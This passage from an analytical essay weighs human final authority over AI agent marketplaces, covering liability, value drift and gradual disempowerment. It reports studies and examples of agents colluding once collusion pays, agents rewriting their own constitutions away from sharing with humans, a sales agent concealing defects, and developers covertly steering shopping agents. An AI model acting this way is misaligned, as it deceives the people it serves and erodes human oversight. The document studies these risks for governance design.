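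Smaller and more recent studies also suggest that people are fairly comfortable with AI in court as long as a person appears to make the decision. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (2026), an online experiment with 264 people, participants rated decisions by a human working with AI about as fair as those by a human alone, and decisions by an AI judge as less fair. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Kenya Survey* describes a nationally representative experiment by Brian Flanagan and colleagues, in which Kenyans saw an AI clerk's influence on a ruling as no less legitimate than a human clerk's. Barysė and Sarel found that people generally considered algorithms fairer for gathering information than for later stages such as making the decision.

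People may want a human to decide for reasons that have little to do with legitimacy. *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2023) proposes that people prefer human reviewers because they expect to be able to influence them. In its online study, people with a stronger desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review. If a seller who lost a dispute has good reason to want a human reviewer because he hopes to persuade them, the buyer has an equally good reason not to want one.

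None of this shows that a right to appeal to a human would narrow the gap. A judge who signs every decision has a different role from one who hears only appeals, and none of these experiments compares an AI ruling that a human can reverse on appeal with a ruling that a human made from the start. The closest evidence is mixed. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues asked 267 people about loan decisions. A right to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer, but they found no evidence that human oversight did. In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios tested several forms of appeal against automated removal of social media content. None made the system seem fairer or more accountable than having no appeal. Many users used their appeals to object to the platform's aims and to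 automation itself, which no reviewer of individual cases could change.

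## Accountability: who answers for a decision

A trader can accept an AI panel's right to rule and still want somebody to answer for a bad ruling. Accountability means that an identifiable party must explain a decision and bear the consequences if it was wrong. Bearing the consequences can mean paying for the harm or correcting the decision, and different people may do each.

Explaining a mistake, compensating for it, reversing it and preventing it from happening again are separate tasks, and an institution can do one well and another badly. Suppose an AI panel misreads a timestamp and wrongly takes $100 from a seller. The company that runs the panel may be able to explain the mistake from its logs. An insurer may pay the $100 without knowing anything about the case. A human reviewer may reverse the ruling but owe the seller nothing for the week she went without her money. If the marketplace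 always compensates the losers but never fixes how the panel reads timestamps, the panel will keep making the same mistake.

A common argument for giving humans the final say is that nobody can fairly answer for a decision they could not have changed, so if no human can overrule the panel, no human is accountable for what it does. This is plausible as an argument about who should be blamed, but much less so as an argument about who should pay.

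### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines can do harm for which nobody is properly to blame. On his account, people are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, meaning they knew the relevant facts and could choose between different actions. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator by specifying in the manual what the machine will do. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode.

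A machine that keeps learning after its sale upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower, then leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour and makes him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it was sold. Matthias adds that a system which learns by trial and error is bound to make some errors. He uses the term "responsibility gap" for cases in which nobody had enough control to take responsibility.

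A human could check every decision and take responsibility for it, but Matthias argues in a footnote that this would make the machine unnecessary. His example is a machine that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. If an expert could watch over every such machine, he says, nobody would need the machine. This objection doesn't rule out human review in an agent marketplace, where a human could hear the few rulings that parties appeal while the panel handles the rest. But it does apply to the thousands of rulings that nobody appeals.

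The gap is also narrower than it first appears, because people chose to use a system that makes errors, even though nobody may have chosen a particular error. The programmer of the cancer machine deliberately made it more likely to alarm a healthy patient than to miss a tumour. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame the programmer for a false alarm, but the programmer can still explain and defend the choice. A marketplace can answer for adopting a panel that gets 2% of its rulings wrong, even if it can't explain why the panel got a particular ruling wrong. Matthias also treats moral blame and legal liability mostly as one problem, although the law often makes people pay for harm that was not their fault.

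### Paying for decisions nobody approved

Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. If a delivery driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist, the delivery firm pays, even though no manager approved this or could have stopped it in time. The firm profits from sending out drivers, and it can train them and buy insurance. This long-established form of accountability does not require the power to overrule each decision.

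Vicarious liability does not transfer directly to AI. Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026) reports that on 7 July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group supported by the Ministry of Justice and chaired by a senior judge, published a statement on how English law treats harm from AI. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) summarises the statement's reasoning. An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot commit a wrong for which somebody else would be vicariously liable. A firm can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI negligently. Some duties also stay with a firm whatever tools it uses. A hospital, for example, has a duty to treat patients safely, so it would probably be liable if an AI system harmed a patient, even if it took care in deciding to use the system. The statement does not bind courts,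 though they are likely to consider it.

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Defendants can still dispute whether the AI caused the harm or whether anyone could have foreseen it, so victims are not guaranteed compensation.

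Liability for an AI panel's decision may depend heavily on whether a court classifies the panel as a product or a service. In the United States, according to *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025), companies can be liable for a defective product however careful they were, while liability for harm from a service usually depends on whether the provider took reasonable care. A seller who lost money because of a faulty panel would therefore have an easier case if the court classified the panel as a product.

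All these rules can make somebody pay without giving any human the last word, but money can't repair every harm. The seller who gets her $100 back with interest has lost very little, but if an agent council releases a patient's medical records, no payment will make them private again. The responsible party may also be unable to pay. An owner with $20,000 who causes a $500,000 loss can repay at most 4% of it, and has little financial reason to worry about the other $480,000.

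For harms like these, someone has to be able to stop the decision before it takes effect. This is the best accountability argument for human authority, but it supports a veto before the records are released, not a right to overturn rulings later.

### When the reviewer takes the blame

Adding a human can make accountability worse if she takes the blame for things she could not control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" instead protects the technology's reputation, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

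One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct display of the water level. The operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps, and over a third of the core melted. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but the plant's managers had ignored repeated problems with clogged filters, and its designers had not given the operators the water-level reading they most needed.

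The crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009, shows how a rule can build in this kind of blame. Under the certification standards Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilots a specified time to take over. If they take over and crash, only the pilots can be said to have failed. An agent institution could easily adopt a similar rule that counts the panel as having worked correctly if a human had 24 hours to object.

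Elish relies on a few famous accidents, and she is writing about public blame in America, not legal liability. Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. Its operators could not see that anything was wrong, and investigators had traced the fault to the software by the time the public heard about the accidents. A reviewer in an agent marketplace would be easier to blame, because she would have the case file and the power to reject the ruling.

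Suppose she spends a minute on each ruling and signs 480 a day. If 2% are wrong and she catches one in seven, roughly the rate at which people stopped dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, she will sign about eight wrong rulings every day. Her name is on all eight, although her employer gave her only a minute for each. The fairness experiments suggested that even a brief human review can win public approval, so an institution could employ her both to gain that approval and to take the blame for its errors. Making the operator pay for every wrong ruling she signs in good faith would give it a reason to allow her more time.

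### Why AI agents are hard to discipline

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) analyses AI agents through agency law, the rules for people who act on behalf of others. It uses agency law as an analogy, since the prevailing view in US law is that a computer program is only a tool of the person using it. The analogy helps because AI agents raise many of the same problems as human agents. An owner might tell an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which products, customers or sales methods are acceptable, so the agent has to interpret it. The agent may also know things the owner doesn't, serve somebody else's interests, or pass the work to other agents.

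People usually manage human agents with rewards, supervision and penalties. Kolt doubts that any of these will work as well on AI agents. A bonus motivates people who want money, but an AI agent may not want any. Programming it to value its own wealth would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Many of its failures will come from a lack of ability, which a bonus can't fix. Fines and prison have no obvious effect on software, and switching an agent off may be expensive if a business depends on it.

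AI agents may act too quickly and in too many places for people to supervise, and some of their decisions, such as how to run an online shop, are hard to judge even afterwards. Kolt cites Crootof, Kaminski and Price, who see something circular in relying on humans to monitor systems meant to outperform them. Other AI agents could do the monitoring fast enough, but they may share the weaknesses of the agents they monitor, and finding a problem doesn't by itself stop it.

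AI agents are easier to study than people in some ways. They can record everything they do, and researchers can run experiments on them that would be impossible with human agents. This should help with the duty to explain, though Kolt cautions that an agent's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached a decision.

The argument about rewards and penalties also applies only to the software. Its owner still cares about money, so having to pay for an agent's mistakes gives the owner a reason to buy a better agent or give it narrower instructions. The difficulty of punishing AI agents is therefore a good reason to make people liable for them, but a weaker reason to have people approve what the agents do.

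It is less clear how to divide liability among those people. Designers, suppliers and users all contribute to what an agent does, and each can blame the others or the agent's autonomy. Kolt warns against making liability depend on control, as agency law sometimes does, because operators could then avoid liability by choosing not to control their agents. Under such a rule, owners might reduce their liability by removing a human override.

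He would instead consider who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. A developer whose safety tests had revealed a flaw might then pay more than a customer who never saw the results. But considering resources could leave a rich company paying for harm it did little to cause.

### Developers as shadow principals

An agent may follow the wishes of parties other than its owner. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, argues that developers, whom she calls shadow principals, have "persistent, extensive, obscured, though incomplete influence" over agents that supposedly act for their users. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, had used the term a few months earlier for platform providers and advertisers as well.

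The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a shopping agent whose developer has instructed it to favour retailers that share revenue with the developer. The customer never sees these instructions. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) warns that there is currently no requirement to disclose such interests and no standard way to do so.

Lee argues that agency law has no suitable category for developers in this position, so courts have no clear basis for imposing duties on them. She wants to adapt existing rules, such as an agent's duty of loyalty, to cover them. Until that happens, an owner could also become a moral crumple zone, paying for conduct that the developer built into the agent. A human override inside the marketplace would not change this unless the reviewer could see the developer's instructions.

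### What tracing an agent to its owner achieves

Nobody can answer for an agent if its owner is unknown. According to the American Arbitration Association's *The Missing Layer in AI-Driven Commerce*, a trustworthy record should establish who is behind an action, on whose behalf they are acting, what the parties agreed, and how far the agent's authority extended. AgentCity ties each agent to a human principal who bears its penalties. Ruan proposes audit trails that the hardware itself signs, which would make them difficult to forge. US Senator Mark Warner has introduced a bill that would require consumer agents to keep records and work under permissions their users can revoke, according to The Regulatory Review.

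Tracing gives a victim somebody to sue and makes it harder for a dishonest owner to return under a new name. It can also show whether an agent exceeded its instructions. It works best when one agent has done one harmful thing, such as selling a fake dataset. When many agents make a rule together, the record can show how each of them voted but not who is responsible for the result.

### Forty votes for a harmful rule

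Suppose a freight marketplace has a council of 60 agents, each with a different owner. To prevent fraud, the council votes 40 to 20 that members may hire only carriers whose insurance certificates use a certain digital format. A small carrier has valid insurance but only a paper certificate. She has no agent on the council. Once the rule takes effect, she loses $2,000 a day, and it takes her ten days to find out why.

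In one version of the marketplace, the operator employs a reviewer who can suspend any rule. The reviewer saw this rule in advance and let it pass, but suspends it two days after the carrier complains. In the other, no human can override the council, and the rule stays in force until the agents vote again on day 40.

| | With a human override | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Who explains | The reviewer, for letting the rule pass; the operator and owners, for the vote | The operator and owners |
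| Who pays | Possibly the operator, for a negligent review; possibly the owners | Possibly the forty owners, or a common fund |
| Who repairs | The reviewer, on day 12 | The council, on day 40 |
| Carrier's loss | $24,000 | $80,000 |

The reviewer's power to override the agents does little to help explain their decision. The reviewer can tell the carrier why the rule seemed harmless, but not why forty agents voted for it. The operator can publish the debate, and the owners can disclose their instructions, though many owners may never have heard of the rule. If thirty of the forty agents ran on the same developer's model, that developer may have influenced the vote more than any owner did, and may be the only party able to explain it.

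It is uncertain whether the carrier would be paid in either version, because businesses can usually choose whom to hire and courts are often reluctant to award damages for carelessness that causes only financial loss. The reviewer could simplify the carrier's case. Because the reviewer is a person, the operator could be vicariously liable if the review was negligent and the carrier was owed a duty of care. The carrier would then have a single defendant to sue. But the owners could also blame the reviewer, since their rule had passed human review.

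Without the reviewer, the carrier has to pursue the owners. Even if she can prove that all forty breached a duty to her, she would normally also have to show that she would have avoided the loss if a particular owner had not breached that duty. Each owner can reply that the rule would have passed with 39 votes anyway. If the vote had been 31 to 29, one switched vote would have produced a tie and defeated the rule, so none of the 31 could have made this excuse. Under this test, the more owners support a harmful rule, the harder it is to hold any of them liable.

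One possible answer is the English law principle of "material contribution". As Mishcon de Reya explains, it applies when several parties have each breached a duty and contributed to the same harm, but no single contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause it. The claimant may then need to show only that a party's breach materially contributed to the harm. The UK taskforce sees no reason in principle why courts could not apply this to harm from AI. The principle fits the council's vote well, although it comes from cases on matters such as industrial disease and medical negligence, not voting.

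Even then, each owner would owe only $2,000 of the $80,000 if they split it equally, and the carrier could spend more than that pursuing each one. A common fund would be more practical. If all 60 members had to deposit $2,000 before joining, the fund would hold $120,000. It could pay the carrier at once and then recover the money from the owners whose agents voted for the rule, all without a human override.

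The override makes the most difference to repair. It saves the carrier $56,000 by ending the rule 28 days sooner. To do this, the reviewer needs only the power to suspend the rule, and the council can then pass a version that accepts paper certificates. The council could get the same result without the reviewer by voting again within two days of a complaint, but its members may not be in a hurry. Even if the forty owners know they will have to pay for the carrier's losses, each day of delay costs them only $50 apiece.

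## Value drift and the power to reverse it

The freight council's rule came to light because it cost one carrier $2,000 a day. An institution can also go wrong through changes too small for anyone to complain about. Value drift occurs when agents' conduct or an institution's rules gradually move away from what the human founders or principals want.

Suppose a marketplace's charter gives buyers a refund when a delivery is "unreasonably late", which the founders took to mean after more than an hour. A seller delivers in 63 minutes, and the AI panel excuses her because 63 is close to 60. The next seller takes 66 minutes and cites that ruling. If each ruling allows 5% more time than the last, the limit passes three hours at the 23rd ruling.

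A human who compared each ruling with the one before would see a difference of only 5%. A reviewer who could overturn only provable errors, as in Ali's experiment, would probably let all 23 stand. To catch the drift, she would have to compare the rulings with the charter. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) discusses a view of law in which principles emerge from the network of precedents, and judges test them by how well they fit together. These 23 rulings fit together very well, but that did not keep them close to the charter.

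Whether a real panel would behave this way depends on its models. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), four of seven models followed the recorded outcomes of very similar cases, and DeepSeek did so even when told not to rely on them. The study detected no such effect for Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol. Some recent models may therefore resist this kind of drift, unless the marketplace tells its panel to follow precedent.

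### Drift, learning and initial mistakes

Drift can occur at three levels. One agent's conduct can change, as when a sales agent that used to disclose defects learns that it sells more by not mentioning them. The mix of values in a population can change even if no individual agent does, as when honest agents lose business and their owners replace them. An institution's rules and precedents can also drift while the agents' values stay the same, as the delivery limit did. A marketplace that tests each agent separately could miss drift at the second and third levels.

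Many changes are not drift. *NitiBench+* (2026) found that 50.7% of the 156,650 Thai court decisions it examined cite law that has since changed. It calls this drift, but legal systems are supposed to amend and repeal laws. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) uses the word for reasonable small updates that add up to behaviour nobody explicitly authorised. On that definition, a change is not drift if someone with the authority to approve the whole change did so. If the marketplace's owners had studied the evidence and chosen a three-hour limit, that would have been learning, even though sellers would have ended up with the same rule.

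An institution can also have the wrong values from the start. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, had three AI models play 1,238 personas based on respondents to the World Values Survey. Each persona had an assigned position on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival (an emphasis on security) to self-expression. In 3,895 conversations, the personas discussed topics such as water limits for farmers, with a memory of their earlier conversations.

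By a strict standard, fewer than half of the personas expressed their assigned values even in their first two conversations. After that they changed little. Strict drift affected 1.9% of personas with GPT-4o, 3.9% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6.4% with Gemma 4 E4B.

The population still ended up with a very different mix of values from the one the researchers had assigned. Personas with traditional and survival values should have made up 10.3%, but ended up at 18.4% with GPT-4o, 37.2% with Gemini and 39.2% with Gemma. The share with moderate positions on both scales, which should have been 19.8%, was between 6.6% and 13.0%. So few personas drifted that most of this distortion was probably present almost from the start. Another AI model judged the personas' values, so the percentages are approximate.

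A marketplace that used its agents' first week as the baseline for measuring drift would have found very little here, and would have accepted the initial error as its standard. It needs a record of what the founders wanted, written before the first agent starts work. Instructing a persona to be persuasive also raised its odds of misrepresenting its assigned values by a factor of three to five. That could be a problem for agents whose job is to argue for their owners.

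### How misconduct spreads

In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested how an agent's record of past rewards affects what it does next. Agents could solve maths problems by reasoning, which deducted 0.2 points from their score, or by using a coding tool, which deducted 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one, where the tool was often necessary. The researchers had trained versions of a small model, Qwen3-4B, to use the tool when appropriate.

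Practice on easy problems taught the agents to skip the tool. In one trained version, tool use on hard problems fell from 57.3% to 17.2% over five rounds, and accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. The original model scored 50.3% after the same practice, so the trained version ended up slightly less accurate than the original. The practice changed only the history in the agent's prompt, so its operator could presumably undo the effect by clearing that history.

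In a second experiment, eight agents chose whether to collude. Each colluder's capital grew by 20% if enough agents colluded and shrank by 20% if too few did. Everyone saw the results. When four colluders were enough, training reduced collusion from 76.8% to as little as 35.7% at first, but the rate rose as agents saw others profit. In one run with trained agents, five colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. When success required six or eight colluders, early attempts failed and collusion often fell to almost nothing.

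Violations therefore spread when they were profitable, and a marketplace could prevent some drift by making them unprofitable, without a human overruling anyone. Drift is also not inevitable. In a bargaining test, agents trained to keep to their assigned roles departed from them at a consistently low rate over six rounds.

A population can also develop a bias that its members lack. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes an experiment by Ashery and colleagues in which pairs from a group of 24 agents earned points for choosing the same name. The groups favoured particular names, although the agents showed no such bias individually. Later work found that interaction could reverse the agents' individual preferences. Screening agents one at a time before they join a market would not reveal these group effects.

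The consequences of value drift may arrive suddenly. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built communities of 25 agents that needed resources to survive, and varied how many agents held a given value. Outcomes shifted abruptly once about 25% of agents lacked benevolence, or once about 75% emphasised power. Because the researchers set these values themselves, the experiment provides evidence of what drift could do but little about how it begins. Communities also did better without an emphasis on tradition, so moving away from a common human value doesn't always harm the group.

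### When agents amend their own rules

*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) simulates AI farmers who grow hops or barley and trade with each other to make beer. Each farmer decides how much beer to send to humans and how much to invest in more farms. It follows a constitution, a short list of principles such as returning at least half its beer to humans, and revises this list after every round.

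Two pressures work against the humans. Revisions meant to raise output can weaken the principle about sharing or replace it with notes about seeds. Generous farmers also expand more slowly, because the chance of taking over a vacant farm is proportional to the amount invested. A farmer who gives away half its beer has half the chance of one who keeps it all. If 10% of farmers are selfish, they take about 18% of the vacancies, and once half are selfish, they take two thirds.

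Farmers who simply shared soon disappeared. Sharing lasted longer when farmers refused to trade with those who didn't share, but it eventually collapsed. It lasted longest when farmers shared and excluded others only while they were in a large enough majority.

*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compared rules that agents could amend with a fixed charter. In one game, six agents repeatedly chose how many of their ten tokens to put into a common pool, which the game multiplied and divided equally. Some groups voted on new rules every ten turns. Others had to contribute everything and pay to punish anyone who didn't, under a charter that an automated search had found beforehand. The table gives average scores, which reward productivity and survival and penalise free-riding.

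| What ten pooled tokens become | No rules | Agents amend the rules | Fixed charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 10 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 7.5 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

The charter did best when pooling created value, but it still made agents contribute when pooling destroyed value, and then it did worse than having no rules. Agents who wrote their own rules adapted to the change, but in 30 runs across three games they never proposed punishment, so their rules depended on voluntary compliance. All the agents used the same model.

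*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five societies of agents for 15 days. Four used a single model each, and the fifth mixed the models. All five started with the same roles and rules, and a 70% vote could change the rules. The outcomes ranged from stable government to the collapse of the entire population. Agents built on the same model also behaved differently in the mixed society than in the single-model one. The study ran each setup only once, so chance may explain some of the differences.

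None of these experiments tests a human override. Chassang assumes there is no human control, Niranjani and colleagues compare ways of making rules, and Akkil and colleagues vary only the models. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) comes closest. Its AI assemblies drafted constitutions with and without human access to their world, but access is not the same as the power to overturn their decisions. The assemblies also did little to guard against drift. They mentioned self-modification several times but treated it like human learning and did not develop the idea further. There is good evidence that drift can happen in small artificial settings, but no direct evidence of how much of it a human with final authority would prevent.

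### The last word as an option

The argument for a human last word therefore has to rest on its value as an option, which people can use later but don't have to. Founders cannot foresee every way their institution might go wrong, so a right to reverse the outcome may be worth its drawbacks even if people seldom use it, much as rare disasters could justify review in the earlier break-even calculation.

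Suppose a council of agents proposes a rule that is equally likely to earn or cost the marketplace $10,000 a year for ten years. If nobody can reverse the rule, its average value is zero. If humans can cancel a bad rule after one year, the possible loss falls from $100,000 to $10,000 and the average value rises to $45,000. If the stakes were ten times as high, the right to cancel would be worth ten times as much. Final human authority can therefore be a reason to let agents experiment more, because humans can reverse their mistakes.

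The option works only if someone notices that the rule is bad, can still judge it correctly, and can still undo it. If each of these has an independent 80% chance, the option works 51% of the time and is worth about $23,000. At 50% each, it works 12.5% of the time and is worth about $5,600. Keeping reviewers ready for $1,000 a year, or $10,000 in total, would make sense in the first case but not in the second. Both values would be lower if the reviewers also cancelled good rules by mistake.

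This option needs to cover only the rules. Individual refunds can still become final after a week, as suggested earlier, while humans keep the power to restore the one-hour limit for future deliveries.

A harmful rule is hard to notice when it does no harm at first. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) had groups of five agents manage a shared fishery by writing laws as computer programs. Software previewed each law's effects before the vote, and laws that passed stayed in force. In a separate test, Rehm gave voters different versions of a law that would expel a member. It passed 8% of the time when the preview named the victim, and 55% of the time when the expulsion would happen only in a future crisis. Showing voters the full program didn't close the gap, although most described the expulsion in their own words.

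Those voters were AI agents, but a person reading hundreds of proposals could also give too little attention to a clause that has no effect yet. A marketplace could simulate each proposed rule in a crisis, such as a week in which half of all deliveries fail, and show reviewers which participants would lose money.

Undoing a change may also take more than restoring the old text. Tallam gave an agent a new self-description that favoured quick, decisive answers, let it build up memories, and then restored the original, more cautious one. An AI judge scored the agent's decisiveness at 2.0 without the change, 7.0 with it and 5.4 after the restoration, so 68% of the shift remained. The test used only five tasks, and a follow-up with two other models could not rule out that any extra text in memory would have changed the answers. If the effect is real, a marketplace that restores its one-hour limit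 should also clear the 23 later rulings from the panel's memory, or the panel may keep following them.

The power to reverse changes is hard to evaluate if nobody has used it. A human panel that has reversed nothing in five years may be overseeing a healthy institution, or it may have stopped paying attention. The marketplace could check whether the panel is still paying attention by occasionally planting a bad rule in a test copy of the system and timing how long the panel takes to notice and cancel it.

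### Gradual disempowerment

The three conditions might hold when humans set up an institution but fail later. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over society without any AI system seizing power. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's labour, taxes and cooperation, and partly because people vote and choose what to buy. If AI systems supply most of the labour, both kinds of influence weaken. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens. Each AI system might follow its instructions exactly while society as a whole moves away from what people want.

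If their argument is right, all three conditions could fail. Laws that AI systems draft and interpret may become too complex for people to understand, and people may need more AI to review them. Companies that insist on strict human oversight may lose business to those that don't. Oversight boards may still exist but struggle to exercise real control.

In the marketplace, sellers might move to a rival that has no human panel and can change its rules faster. With less fee income, the panel would employ fewer people and rely on AI summaries. Thousands of contracts would come to depend on rules that the panel had never examined, which would make those rules very expensive to reverse. The panel would keep its formal authority, so people might never see a vote that alerted them to the loss. In the earlier example, founders who expected each condition to hold 80% of the time might find that the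 figure had fallen to 50% by the time they needed the option.

Kulveit and colleagues describe how this could happen but do not estimate how likely it is. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. Competition could also favour oversight if traders were willing to pay more for a marketplace with a reliable human panel. But in Anthropic's tests, people stopped fewer dangerous commands the longer they supervised a coding agent, which already gives some support to the worry about human judgment.

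Among other responses, Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence, for example by tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems. A marketplace could record how many rule changes a person had read in full and how long it takes to reverse one in a drill. It could also make each new rule expire after a year unless humans renew it. If they stopped paying attention, the old rule would return instead of the new one becoming entrenched. However, some good rules would also expire, and busy reviewers might renew everything without reading it.

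### Changing values and changing reviewers

People's own values change too, so reversing a change isn't always a correction. The marketplace's founders may have chosen a one-hour limit because most early deliveries were small files, and today's traders may prefer three hours. If reviewers always restored the founders' intentions, people who left years ago would still decide the rules. The option argument doesn't require that, only that people today can compare the two limits and keep the longer one if they prefer it.

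*Living constitutions* (2026) proposes keeping that choice open with a charter for AI systems that people can continually revise. The charter marks each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined, and records the positions it did not adopt. A reviewer could then tell whether a decision departs from a settled rule, which someone should have to justify, or concerns a point the founders left open. So far the proposal has been tested only in computer simulations, which varied the share of bad actors in the population and the share of committee seats held by developers. The results depend heavily on such assumptions.

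Reviewers can also drift along with the institution. Someone who reads the panel's rulings every day may come to think of three hours as normal. *Who Drifted* (2026) addresses a similar problem with AI models that grade other AI systems. When the scores change, the cause may be either the system or the grader. The paper proposes a fixed set of cases that people label before monitoring starts. If the grader later answers those same cases differently, the grader has drifted.

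The marketplace could have its founders decide 50 invented disputes at the start, then put the same disputes to the panel and the reviewers every few months. If the founders ordered a refund for a delivery that took 90 minutes, a panel following its own precedents would refuse it by the ninth ruling, when the limit reaches 93 minutes. Human reviewers might remember their earlier answers, so the marketplace should save some disputes for later rounds. When a reviewer's answer changes, somebody still has to decide whether she was right to change her mind.

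### Whether a fixed charter is safer

A charter that nobody can change protects against bad changes by the agents or their reviewers, but it also rules out useful ones. If software had enforced a limit of exactly 60 minutes, the limit could not have risen to three hours, but the seller whose buyer had a broken server would also have been penalised. The fixed charter in Niranjani and colleagues' experiment protected cooperation until conditions changed, then forced the agents to waste their tokens. AgentCity prevents agents from changing its basic procedures, but Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that keeping its treasury sustainable requires actively recalibrating the constitution.

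Chassang's simulation gives another reason to avoid rigid rules. Farmers who always shared and refused to trade with anyone less strict lost badly once they were in the minority. The more durable farmers stopped sharing when they were outnumbered and could resume later. Humans get less beer in the meantime, but they would get none from farmers who had gone out of business.

A fixed charter still has some advantages over case-by-case overrides. A clear written limit would have prevented all 23 rulings, while overriding the 23rd would help one buyer. Fixed rules are most useful when they are unlikely to need changing or when agents would gain from weakening them, as with the rule that humans may reverse what the agents enact. Niranjani and colleagues suggest starting with a charter developed in advance and letting agents amend it as conditions change. Requiring human approval for each amendment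 would add a safeguard, but they did not test this.

### Bodies that guard founding values

People who hear appeals all day may have no time to compare the rules with the charter. In *Governance by Design*, Ruan (2026) argues that agent societies need separate institutions to preserve their core values. The design follows the sociologist Talcott Parsons, who held that every viable society must secure resources, pursue shared goals, hold its members together and maintain its values. Ruan compares maintaining values to the setting on a thermostat, which uses very little energy but controls the furnace. The institutions that preserve values would constrain those that make laws, which would constrain the economy.

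Ruan checked OpenClaw, a large ecosystem of independently run agents, for 64 functions derived from Parsons's theory and found evidence of at most 19% of them. The ecosystem had technical infrastructure but almost no active governance, and nothing that grounded its rules in shared values. How much this matters depends on whether these are the right functions for software agents, and a missing function is not itself evidence of harm. Ruan presents the framework as a specification for designers, not a prediction, and accepts that deceptive agents would try to get around the institutions it recommends.

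The best reason for a separate body is that drift is hard to see one case at a time. A few people who don't hear appeals could put the founders' disputes to the panel, read a year's rule changes in order, and check whether small sellers lose more often than they used to. They would need little power to be useful. Letting them suspend a rule and require a new human vote on it, but not write a replacement, would limit the damage they could do if they abused their position.

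A separate body of guardians still faces the pressures that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A body that finds nothing in most years is an easy target for budget cuts, and its members may depend on the same AI summaries as everyone else. They may also mistake their own preferences for the founders' values, especially where the charter uses words like "unreasonably". Before relying on the guardians, a marketplace could run a simulation in which the panel's rulings slowly move away from the charter, to see whether the guardians notice sooner than the people who hear appeals.

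## Principals, courts or no humans

Guardians who can suspend a rule but not replace it leave the final decision to someone else. That could be the principals who own the agents, a court or arbitrator, or the agents themselves with no human above them. A marketplace can divide decisions among these three.

### Principals

A restaurant owner knows better than any judge whether she wanted fresh or frozen fish. If her agent orders the wrong kind, she will probably notice, because she is paying for it. If she can cancel the order before anyone has packed it, other people lose almost nothing.

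She should not have the same power once the seller objects. If she could cancel any ruling against her, she would be judging her own case, and few sellers would trade with her agent. Giving the power to all the principals together avoids this, but they will often disagree. If each of the 60 owners in the freight marketplace could veto a new rule and independently had a 2% chance of objecting, they would block 70% of rules. Majority voting would prevent the deadlock, but 31 owners could then overrule the other 29. Neither arrangement helps the small carrier with the paper certificate, since all 60 owners might be content to exclude her.

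### Courts

The carrier can go to court even though she never joined the marketplace. A judge has no stake in the result, can order both sides to produce evidence, and can make the loser pay. But a small claim can take 41 weeks to reach trial in England and Wales, and a judge's orders are usually enforceable in only one country.

GenLayer argues that traditional courts don't enforce their decisions across borders and that AI agents can't use them. Although an agent cannot sue, its owner can. Arbitrators' rulings are also easier to enforce abroad than court judgments, because most countries have joined the New York Convention, a 1958 treaty under which their courts enforce arbitrators' rulings made in other countries.

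Courts may also become involved whether or not designers want them to. The American Arbitration Association's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* summarises a paper by Bridget McCormack, the association's president, and David Hoffman, a law professor. They expect courts and regulators to settle agents' disputes with doctrines not designed for autonomous agents, and think the results will probably be costly, fragmented and unpredictable.

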